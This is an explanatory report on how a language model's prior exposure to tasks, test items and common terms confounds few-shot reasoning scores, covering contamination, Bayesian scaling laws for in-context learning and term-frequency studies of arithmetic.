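# How Prior Knowledge of a Task Confounds Few-Shot Reasoning Tests of Language Models, and How to Estimate It Without the Training Data

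## What does a few-shot test measure, and where does prior knowledge enter?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, much of it from the web. During this stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make later predictions slightly better. Afterwards, a user supplies some text, called the prompt, which the model continues.

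A few-shot test gives a model a prompt with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. To test addition, the prompt might contain two solved sums, "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124" and "Q: What is 15 plus 62? A: 77", followed by "Q: What is 31 plus 27? A:". The model gets the item right if it continues with 58. Each solved sum is called a demonstration, and a test with k demonstrations in the prompt is a k-shot test, so this one is two-shot. A zero-shot test has no demonstrations. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so any gain from the demonstrations comes from their presence in the prompt. This gain is called in-context learning.

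The terms few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot became standard with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* as three settings for testing the model. Few-shot meant as many demonstrations as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. One-shot meant a single demonstration plus a description of the task in ordinary language, and zero-shot meant the description alone. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the weights on thousands of solved examples of one task. Few-shot testing was appealing because it seemed to need almost no solved examples.

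"Almost none" can be misleading even apart from pretraining, because researchers often choose a prompt's wording by trying it on many held-out examples, as Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. When they chose wordings using only the five demonstrations, accuracy on a fact-retrieval benchmark was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best wording.

### One score, two sources

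Suppose two models both score 80 percent on the addition test. One saw millions of sums in pretraining, and the demonstrations only signaled that it should add. The other had hardly seen addition and learned the rule from the prompt. Their equal scores show that they add equally well, but not that they differ in how much they learned from the prompt. Prior knowledge is a confound because what a model knew beforehand and what it learned from the demonstrations both contribute to the same score.

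GPT-3's results suggest how much the mix of prior knowledge and learning from demonstrations can vary between tasks. The model multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 19.8 percent of the time with no demonstrations and 29.2 percent with a full set. Demonstrations helped much more on a puzzle Brown and colleagues invented, in which the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Accuracy there rose from 8.3 percent to 67.2 percent. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned the puzzle at test time, but admitted they could not be certain that such puzzles were missing from the corpus.

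"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, deliberately leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it saw in training. Its definition of "few-shot" covers both, and it describes a range of possibilities. At one end, the training data already contains examples just like the test's. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch.

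Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two ends names that have stuck. Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows. Task learning means using them to acquire a mapping from inputs to answers that it did not know. Their example of recognition is a prompt full of film reviews, each with a label saying that the sentiment is positive or negative. A model that has met plenty of reviews can tell what is wanted from the reviews and the labels alone, even if somebody has shuffled which label goes with which review. For a model that only recognises tasks, therefore:

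*p*(answer | new input, demonstrations) = *p*(answer | new input, list of inputs, list of labels)

A model that only recognises the task gives the same answers whether the demonstrations are shown as pairs or with the pairing removed. If the model learns the task from the demonstrations, removing the pairing changes its answers, because the pairing carries the information. Suppose the prompt says that 48 plus 76 is 125 and 15 plus 62 is 78, so the rule is "add, then add one more". A model that merely recognises addition will give the ordinary sum and get every new item wrong.

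Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than the equation suggests. A model might handle the altered sums by matching them to an "off by one" pattern it met in pretraining, and Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

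### How a model can meet a task before the test

Prior knowledge enters most directly when the training data contains the test item itself, which researchers call test-data contamination. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this. GPT-3's arithmetic test seems to have had little contamination of this kind. Brown and colleagues searched the model's training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17.

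A reworded item is harder to spot. One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and asks what Janet earns from the eggs left over after breakfast and baking. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) rewords it so that the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", keeping the same numbers and answer. A search for shared ten-word sequences does not match the two versions. Yet fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on reworded GSM8K test problems raised its score on the originals from 28.7 to 95.3 percent.

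A model may also have seen other examples of the same task, such as solved sums that are not in the addition test or labelled reviews that are not in a film-review benchmark. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) named this task contamination, and they report that models beat a trivial baseline far more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on newer ones. They define "few-shot" more strictly than Brown et al. do in the GPT-3 paper, counting every example the model has ever seen instead of only those in the prompt. Under this definition, a model trained on a thousand solved sums is not doing few-shot addition, even if its prompt contains only a few examples.

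Training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise a model's accuracy on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. Accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on those puzzles.

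A model may also have practised the answer format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared models from before and after November 2023 on ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage). In the standard version of both tests, the evaluator takes whichever answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on this version over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. A large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, with all four options listed and the model picking one. Because the questions were the same, familiarity with multiple choice explains the change more easily than memory of the questions does. They call using knowledge of an evaluation task during training "training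 on the test task", and insist that it is not malpractice. Developers train on questions and answers because they want models that answer questions.

Format can even make a few-shot score too low. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model built for mathematics, on five benchmarks. It averaged 23.8 percent with four demonstrations and 38.2 percent with only the question. They suspect that the pretraining data included questions run together with their answers, in which case the demonstrations only made the prompt less like the model's training text.

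The most diffuse way prior knowledge enters a test is through terms that appear often in the training corpus. For example, "What is 24 times 42?" contains 24, which people also use when they write about the hours in a day. A model may have seen 24 far more often than 83, in arithmetic and elsewhere. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy rose with the frequency of terms in the corpus.

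### Why deleting copies is not enough

Developers usually protect a benchmark by deleting training text that shares a long enough string with a test item. The string was 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This kind of filter can flag too many items. For GPT-3, it flagged over 90 percent of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but Brown and colleagues inspected them and found that the corpus contained the source passages without the questions and answers.

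The worse problem is that filters miss most reworded duplicates of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or code, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran several developers' published filters over the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent, and all of them together removed 10.9 percent of the duplicates of programming-contest problems and 0.6 percent of those for MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after exact copies are deleted, including fragments of solutions, discussions of the problem and synthetic data.

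Some teams now go further. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. That should catch many reworded items. But it looks for overlap between individual tasks, so it misses practice on other tasks of the same sort, as well as exposure to the answer format and the common terms. It would be odd to delete all of that material, because a model trained without solved sums, multiple-choice questions or the number 24 would be a poor one.

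### What an evaluator can observe

If researchers can't filter out prior knowledge, they can measure it instead. How well they can do this depends on what the developer has made available.

| Access | What it allows an evaluator to measure |
|---|---|
| Text output only | Scores under different prompts and numbers of demonstrations; whether the model recites test items or examples of the task; scores on datasets from before and after the training data's cut-off date |
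| Output probabilities | How probable the model rates each candidate answer, or the exact wording of a test item |
| Open weights | How much the model still gains from further practice on the task; what its internal numbers reveal about its training |
| Open corpus | How often terms occur; whether test items, reworded items or other examples of the task are present |

When only a model's text output is available, signs that it has seen a dataset are much stronger evidence than the absence of such signs. Li and Flanigan argue that a model that recites a dataset's examples has almost certainly seen them, but that failure to recite them proves little. Yang and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect a model trained on reworded examples to complete the original wording.

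Probabilities give a finer scale than right and wrong, and they allow a crude correction for one kind of prior knowledge. On a few multiple-choice benchmarks, Brown and colleagues divided the probability of each answer given the question by its probability given only the word "Answer:". This removes the advantage an answer gets from simply being a common phrase.

Researchers can run experiments on models with open weights. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same data for a task before testing it, which evens out much of the difference in the models' earlier training on that task, even when that earlier training is unknown.

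When a model's training data is public, researchers can count how often a task appears in it, and the tools for doing so have improved quickly. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in under 0.3 seconds. It allows for substituted, added and missing words, and finds contamination that exact search misses. Searching by meaning is still slower. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight high-end processors to index Olmo 3's later training data and only 1 percent of its pretraining data. Even an exact count measures only the model's exposure to a task, and finding out how much the model retained requires testing it.

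### When the confound matters

Whether prior knowledge matters depends on what the test score is used to claim. A firm that wants software to total its invoices can try several models on a sample of invoices and buy the most accurate. It doesn't need to know how the model learned arithmetic, as long as the sample resembles the invoices to come. But if someone claims that a model learned addition from two demonstrations, or that it can reason through problems unlike any in its training data, the claim is about what produced the score. Prior knowledge is then a rival explanation, and the claim fails unless the evidence rules it out. Prior knowledge also confounds comparisons between developers' methods, since one model may outscore another only because it was trained more on the kind of question in the test.

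Spiesberger and colleagues argue that even perfect performance in between familiar examples may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. A model that handles the firm's usual invoices perfectly, for example, might fail on one unlike any in the firm's sample. They accept in part the objection that this matters little in practice, since developers could try to include every common task in the training data, and a model might then be useful whether or not it could handle anything new. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking, because they consider the gains on benchmarks confounded but not illusory.

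## How do prior knowledge and examples combine in one score?

Bayes' rule is the standard way in statistics to combine prior beliefs with new evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the hypotheses are tasks and the evidence is a set of demonstrations, the rule gives a formula for how a score should rise as demonstrations are added.

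Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something close to this. Most documents stick to one kind of content, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, runs from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which kind of document it is reading, so pretraining gives it practice at this. A prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", calls for the same inference. Few documents look like that, but the demonstrations are far more probable under "biography" than under "recipe", and a model that has inferred "biography" will continue with "Polish". In symbols:

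*p*(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of *p*(answer | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt)

Each demonstration shifts probability towards the concepts that predict it well, and the probability of the wrong concepts falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations the predictions become as accurate as possible, on two main conditions. The model must have learned the right concept in pretraining, and the demonstrations must point to it strongly enough to outweigh the effect of the prompt's unusual format. On this account, in-context learning consists entirely of task recognition.

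A model doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes in-context learning as amortized inference, in which pretraining on many tasks produces a network whose outputs approximate those of Bayes' rule, although the network never applies the rule to an explicit prior.

### A formula for the learning curve

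*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns this account into a formula for the learning curve, which is the score as a function of the number of demonstrations. The score here is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. In the simplest version, the model has two hypotheses about what it is being prompted to do: the tested task or something else.

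| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of demonstrations in the prompt |
| ρ+ | Prior probability of the tested task, before any demonstration |
| ρ− | Prior probability of the alternative, equal to 1 − ρ+ |
| P+ | Probability of the correct answer if the model is doing the tested task |
| P− | Probability of the correct answer if the model is doing something else |
| K | Efficiency, or how much evidence the model takes from one demonstration |

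With K = 1, each demonstration counts as exactly one application of Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues let K vary because a demonstration can be several words long and some demonstrations are more informative than others. The law is:

score(n) = (ρ+ · (P+)^(Kn+1) + ρ− · (P−)^(Kn+1)) / (ρ+ · (P+)^(Kn) + ρ− · (P−)^(Kn))

It is easier to read after a little algebra. Let s(n) be the first term of the denominator divided by the whole denominator. This is the probability, after n demonstrations, that the prompt is asking for the tested task. Then:

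score(n) = P− + (P+ − P−) · s(n)

log(s(n) / (1 − s(n))) = log(ρ+/ρ−) + K · n · log(P+/P−)

The first line gives a score that rises from near P− towards P+ as the model identifies the task. The second is linear in n, starting at the log-odds of the task before any demonstration, with a slope equal to the evidence each demonstration adds.

Suppose two models have to label headlines as politics, sport or business. For both, K = 1, P+ = 0.9 and P− = 0.3, so each demonstration triples the odds in favour of the task. They differ only in their priors for the task, which are 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) for the first model and 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999) for the second. After four demonstrations, the first model's odds are 81 to 1 in favour, while the second's are still about 12 to 1 against.

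| Demonstrations | Score with prior 0.5 | Score with prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With four demonstrations, these models score more than 50 points apart, even though they label headlines equally well once they have identified the task. The difference is gone by sixteen demonstrations, but someone who ran only the four-shot test might conclude that the second model can't classify headlines.

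The prior ρ+ is therefore only part of what this report calls prior knowledge. It measures how much weight a model gives the task, while P+ reflects how well the model can do it. In Xie and colleagues' account, that skill also comes from pretraining. A model trained heavily on the task can still have a low ρ+ if the prompt looks like the start of something else.

When two models share the same P+, P− and K, their learning curves have the same shape, but one is shifted sideways. In the example, the second model needs about 6.3 demonstrations to reach the first model's zero-shot score. Each further tenfold cut in its prior odds would add roughly 2.1 demonstrations. Even with a prior of one in a billion, it would reach the halfway point at about the nineteenth demonstration, as long as every demonstration provided this much evidence.

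*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses this kind of exchange rate to value a task description by the number of extra demonstrations a model would need to make equally small errors without it. The description acts as a prior in their analysis, so ρ+ depends on both the model and the prompt. Adding "label each headline by topic" to the prompt would raise ρ+ without changing the model.

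### Estimating the prior from a curve

Because the prior affects the shape of the curve, an evaluator can try to estimate the prior from the curve, without access to the pretraining corpus. The evaluator runs the test with many different numbers of demonstrations, records the average probability of the correct answer at each, and searches for the values of ρ+, P+, P− and K that bring the formula closest to those averages.

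To test the method against a known prior, Arora and colleagues used GINC, an artificial language that Xie and colleagues built from five random processes, each generating its own kind of symbol sequence. They trained small models on documents drawn equally from all five, so the true prior for each process was one in five. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. They came closer to uniform when each demonstration was longer, although the true prior hadn't changed, so the estimates from short demonstrations were partly wrong. The fitted K also rose with length, as it should if longer demonstrations are more informative.

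Arora and colleagues also fitted the Bayesian law to the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest. The typical error, as a fraction of the average score, was 0.049, against 0.062 for a power law, a standard formula that isn't based on Bayesian reasoning. When they fitted the first 10 percent or more, the power law predicted the rest about as well. When they fitted whole curves, the Bayesian law and its three rivals all had errors between 0.027 and 0.028.

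Predicting a curve is also easier than recovering the prior behind it, because a model with a low prior can produce nearly the same short curve as one with a higher prior that learns less from each demonstration. For example, the second headline model has a prior of 0.001 and K = 1, while another model might have a prior of 0.009 and K = 0.5. With zero to four demonstrations, their scores differ by at most about one point. On a test of 1,000 items, random error in each score would be about 1.4 points, so the evaluator could not tell them apart. At eight demonstrations, however, the scores are 0.82 and 0.55.

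Longer prompts solve this problem for unfamiliar tasks, but on a familiar task the evaluator never sees P− directly, because a model with a prior of about 0.5 already scores well above P− with zero demonstrations. However many demonstrations the evaluator adds, the first headline model, with a prior of 0.5 and P− = 0.3, scores within 2 points of a model with a prior of 0.25, P− = 0.5 and K = 2.7.

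Arora and colleagues faced a more general form of this difficulty. Their full law has a separate probability for every pairing of a true task with a wrong guess, and the curve doesn't show any of these directly. When all of them were free to vary, the law's error in extrapolating from the first 5 percent of the curve was 0.182. Allowing only one per task reduced the error to 0.049. They also used a single K for all five tasks, which makes K easier to estimate, but an evaluator with one benchmark and one model can't do that.

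The evidence for the law is weaker on real benchmarks. Arora and colleagues fitted curves for seven Gemma and Llama models on benchmarks including CREAK, a set of true-or-false statements that require common sense, and LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. On CREAK, the Bayesian law fitted slightly worse than the best competing law for every model. On LogiQA, all four laws had the same error to four decimal places for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. If formulas with such different shapes fit equally well, the data probably do little to determine the curve's shape, and the fitted prior is not very trustworthy.

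For the base version of that model, which has had no instruction tuning, the fitted P+ was 0.53 on CREAK, where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.23 on LogiQA, where guessing among four options gives 0.25. Its fitted K on LogiQA was 0.03, against 1.54 for the instruction-tuned version. When P+ is no better than guessing, there is almost nothing for demonstrations to reveal, and the estimates of K and the prior are close to arbitrary. The 46-fold difference in K therefore doesn't mean that instruction tuning made the model that much better at learning from demonstrations.

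### Do models really follow Bayes' rule?

The formula assumes that every demonstration is identical, but in a real test some reveal the task much faster than others. Different prompts therefore reach the turning point after different numbers of demonstrations, and the average curve rises more gently than the individual ones. Fitting the formula to this average curve gives a weaker slope. To keep the turning point in the same place, the fitted line must also start higher, which makes an unfamiliar task look more familiar than it is.

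Evidence that accumulates at a diminishing rate causes the same error. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) also models the log-odds as a prior plus evidence from the prompt, and its model closely predicts the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. But in that model the evidence from n demonstrations grows as n^(1−α), with α positive, so later demonstrations add less than earlier ones. A straight line fitted to this flattening curve will be too high at zero demonstrations.

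The law also cannot account for demonstrations that lower the score, because the score can only rise with n as long as P+ is above P−. Xie and colleagues found settings in GINC where a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none, and suspected that the unfamiliar prompt format was the cause. In a real case, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower with four demonstrations than with only the question, and no choice of prior and K can fit that result.

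Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Suppose a prompt lists the results of 50 patients in a drug trial, and a model invents results for several more before predicting the next patient's outcome. The invented results contain no new information about the drug. They may change a Bayesian learner's prediction on any single run, but the changes must average out to zero over many runs. This is called the martingale property. The tests found violations of it, including predictions that drifted as the models invented more data. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires.

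Newer models can come much closer, at least when they reason before answering. Nguyen and colleagues showed six models a few numbers drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean, and a sentence saying roughly where that mean lay. In the most informative version, the sentence carried as much information as 36 such numbers. The ideal prediction is then a weighted average, (36 · m + n · ȳ) / (36 + n), where m is the value given in the sentence and ȳ is the average of the n numbers shown. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the benefit that an ideal predictor gets from the sentence. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal predictor.

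This only partly answers Falck and colleagues, because the prior was written in the prompt, where a reasoning model can do the arithmetic step by step. The model can't do the same with a prior left over from pretraining, because it has no written value to look up and weight correctly.

Arora and colleagues claim only that the behaviour of real models is compatible with a Bayesian account, because other laws fit equally well. Their caution seems right. The formula explains why a low few-shot score can have several causes, and it can rank tasks by how many demonstrations a model needs, but a fitted prior of, say, 0.02 should not be taken literally.

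### Tasks that are not among the hypotheses

If a task's prior is exactly zero, multiplying it by any amount of evidence leaves it at zero. So on the strict Bayesian account, a model can never learn a task that was not among its hypotheses, however long the prompt. Xie and colleagues saw this in GINC, where a small model failed on prompts from five random processes that were not in its training data.

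Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this depends on how many tasks the model was pretrained on. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights, and each output was the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Given up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, the model had to predict the next output. Pretraining used only a fixed set of weight lists. The researchers compared the model with two ideal predictors. One considers only the lists in the pretraining set, and the other, ridge regression, considers every possible list.

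With up to about 64 training tasks, the model matched the first predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same tasks changed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). With fewer tasks, it pulled the model back towards the tasks it had seen, while with more tasks it made the model better at new ones, even though a predictor that considered only the training tasks would have had a lower training error.

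Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian because the model departs from the best predictor for its training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a prior spread over all weight lists. The model behaves as though its prior included tasks it wasn't trained on.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that treats the two predictors as competing strategies, one that memorizes the training tasks and one that generalizes. Memorizing usually gives a lower training error, but it becomes more complex with every task added, and training favours simple solutions. A model therefore memorizes when there are few tasks and generalizes when there are many, at least for a long time. At intermediate numbers, it can first learn to generalize and then lose the ability as training continues. A weighted average of the two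 strategies predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly, in regression and in two other artificial settings.

A new list of weights is still only fairly modest novelty, because every task in these experiments is a weighted sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a model on weighted sums and tested it on quadratic functions. Given enough examples, its predictions resembled those of a straight-line model fitted to the curved data. Training on a wider variety of weighted sums did not help. They also asked Llama 3 8B to sort words into ten classes by a random rule, and it scored close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. The rule was learnable, since a much smaller model trained on such rules learned it. Llama 3 8B is small by the standards of 2026, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models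 can do.

It is hard to say where real language tasks fall on this scale. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a web corpus into tasks or count them. A task that looks new may be a new combination of familiar parts, just as a new list of weights still defines a weighted sum. A learning curve that stays flat for eight demonstrations doesn't settle the matter either, because the task could be outside the model's hypotheses, or it could have a tiny prior and the curve would have risen at the twentieth demonstration.

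## Do models do better on items whose terms are common in their training text?

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" argues that GPT-3 was not just reciting sums from memory. The model got 80.2 percent of three-digit additions right, yet a search of its training data turned up almost none of the test problems. For subtraction, the search found 2 of 2,000. The model's wrong answers also suggested calculation rather than recall, since it often failed to carry a 1, a mistake people make when they work out a sum.

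This search could find only whole arithmetic problems. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether accuracy depends on how often the individual numbers occur in the corpus. Someone who multiplies on paper finds 23 times 18 about as easy as 24 times 18. GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, got 24 times 18 right but answered 462 instead of 414 for 23 times 18. Across many such items, it was over 20 percentage points more accurate with 24 than with 23, and 24 is more common in its corpus.

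### From corpus counts to test items

Outsiders can't count how often numbers appear in GPT-3's training data, because OpenAI has not released it. Razeghi and colleagues therefore used GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. The research group EleutherAI trained all three on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text from 22 sources.

The researchers first counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits appeared in the Pile. They also counted how often two or three terms appeared within five words of each other. The phrase "24 bottles at 18 dollars" would add one to the count for the pair 24 and 18, even though it doesn't multiply them.

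The study used 11 sets of test items built from common terms. The multiplication and addition sets had 5,000 items each, with a first number that was below 100 and among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, and a second number from 1 to 50. Two more sets used the same pairs of numbers but replaced "times" or "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation. The other seven sets asked for conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, and had 79 or 100 items each. Even the "rare" numbers in the arithmetic tests occur millions of times in the Pile, so the study compares very common numbers with less common ones.

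They tested GPT-J with 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, using prompts such as "Q: What is 24 times 18? A:". They drew the demonstrations at random from the same set of items, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. They tested the two smaller models only on arithmetic, with 2 and 8 demonstrations.

### The performance gap

To summarize the effect of frequency in one number, Razeghi and colleagues defined the performance gap. It is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

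Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω>90%) − Acc(Ω<10%)

Here Ω is the list of terms, each with its frequency and the model's average accuracy on items that contain it. In an invented example with ten numbers, the accuracy for 24 is the average over all items that begin "What is 24 times".

| First number | Occurrences in the corpus (millions) | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 20 | 41 | 65 |
| 12 | 35 | 60 |
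| 15 | 33 | 45 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 24 | 22 | 30 |
| 18 | 20 | 25 |
| 23 | 14 | 20 |
| 47 | 6 | 15 |
| 83 | 4 | 10 |

The average accuracy is 40 percent. The top and bottom tenths each contain one number, so the gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points. The eight numbers in between don't affect the gap. If they all had an accuracy of 37.5 percent, the average and the gap would stay the same, but frequency would make no difference among those eight. Razeghi and colleagues also plotted accuracy across the whole range of frequencies, where this problem would be visible.

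The average accuracy also limits the gap, which can't exceed ten times the average accuracy or ten times the average error rate. If the average accuracy were 3 percent, the ten accuracies would add up to 30, so accuracy on any one number could be at most 30 percent and the gap could be at most 30 points. If the average were 99 percent, the ten error rates would add up to 10, so the gap could be at most 10 points.

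The same formula works for combinations of terms. The researchers computed three gaps, based on how often the first number occurs, how often the two numbers occur near each other, and how often the first number occurs near the correct answer.

### Multiplication, addition and time

These are GPT-J's results with two demonstrations:

| Task | Accuracy (percent) | Gap by first number (points) | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
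|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Multiplication, written "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Addition, written "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |

A gap of 77.6 points means GPT-J got at least 77.6 percent of multiplications right when the first number was among the most common, and at most 22.4 percent when it was among the least common. An average of 35.9 percent describes neither group well. The gap in addition was much smaller, partly because GPT-J got most additions right. The smaller models were less accurate, and they too were right more often when the numbers were common.

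GPT-J got 1.6 percent of the additions right without demonstrations and 88.2 percent with two. Two solved sums can't have taught it to add, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from showing it what kind of answer the prompt called for. More demonstrations made little difference. With 16, accuracy was 88.6 percent and the gap was 16.4 points.

Later in 2022, the researchers published a revised study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*. Both numbers now ranged from 0 to 99, which gave 10,000 items per operation. Two-shot accuracy fell to 25.5 percent in multiplication, with a gap of 69.2 points, and to 80.6 percent in addition, with a gap of 29.2 points. The two versions' figures aren't interchangeable, but they show the same pattern.

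The revised study also checked whether memorized equations could explain the gap. Razeghi and colleagues removed the combinations of two numbers and an answer on which GPT-J was more than 85 percent accurate, treating these as probably memorized. Accuracy on the remaining items still depended strongly on frequency. High accuracy is a crude sign of memorization, because a model can also get items right by calculating. But removing the easiest items should have weakened the relationship with frequency, so the strong relationship that remained suggests that recall of whole equations was not the only cause.

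Razeghi and colleagues expected GPT-J to do better on time conversions than on multiplication, because each conversion always multiplies by the same number. With 16 demonstrations, it converted minutes to seconds correctly 58.4 percent of the time, but the gap by number and unit was 82.7 points. In several conversions, the gap grew as demonstrations were added, which they took as a sign that the model improved mostly on common items. But for years to months, accuracy rose from 21.8 to 56.7 percent between 2 and 16 demonstrations, while the gap stayed at about 58 points. For weeks to days, the gap dropped from 70.6 to 22.1 points between 8 and 16 demonstrations, although accuracy hardly changed. A tenth of 100 items is only ten questions, so swings like this may well be noise.

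Converting decades to years was the exception. With two demonstrations, GPT-J was 76.5 percent accurate and the gap was 38.8 points. With four, accuracy was 96.7 percent and the gap was 2.9 points, and with eight or more the gap was zero. The researchers explain that the task only requires adding a 0 to the end of the number, a rule simple enough for the model to apply to any number. They also say they may have counted the wrong terms for this task. The four-shot result is the most informative because the gap could have been as large as 33 points at that accuracy, whereas with 16 demonstrations GPT-J got every item right, so the gap had to be zero.

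### When the operation is hidden

The tasks with "#" come closest to isolating what a model learns from its prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) introduced the idea, disguising the operator in arithmetic expressions to test whether the model could work out its meaning. A prompt might give "Q: What is 6 # 7? A: 42" and "Q: What is 12 # 5? A: 60", then ask for 24 # 18. Only the demonstrations show that "#" means multiplication.

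GPT-J was bad at this, but it improved with more demonstrations, and the gap by first number grew too:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on hidden multiplication (percent) | Gap (points) | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap divided by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 31 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 20.9 | 57 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 31.3 | 94 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 100 | 3.6 |

Razeghi and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-J was matching patterns from its pretraining data rather than working out the operation. They note that it added far more accurately when the prompt contained "plus". If the demonstrations had taught it what "#" meant, their benefit should not have depended so much on how common the numbers were.

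However, the gap could hardly have been large at first, because GPT-J got only 3.1 percent of items right. Even if all of its correct answers had involved the most common numbers, the gap would have been 31 points. The gap then grew proportionally less than accuracy did. If accuracy had risen by the same factor for every number, the gap at 16 demonstrations would have been 50 points, but it was 39.6. So the growth of the gap is poor evidence that demonstrations helped disproportionately with common numbers.

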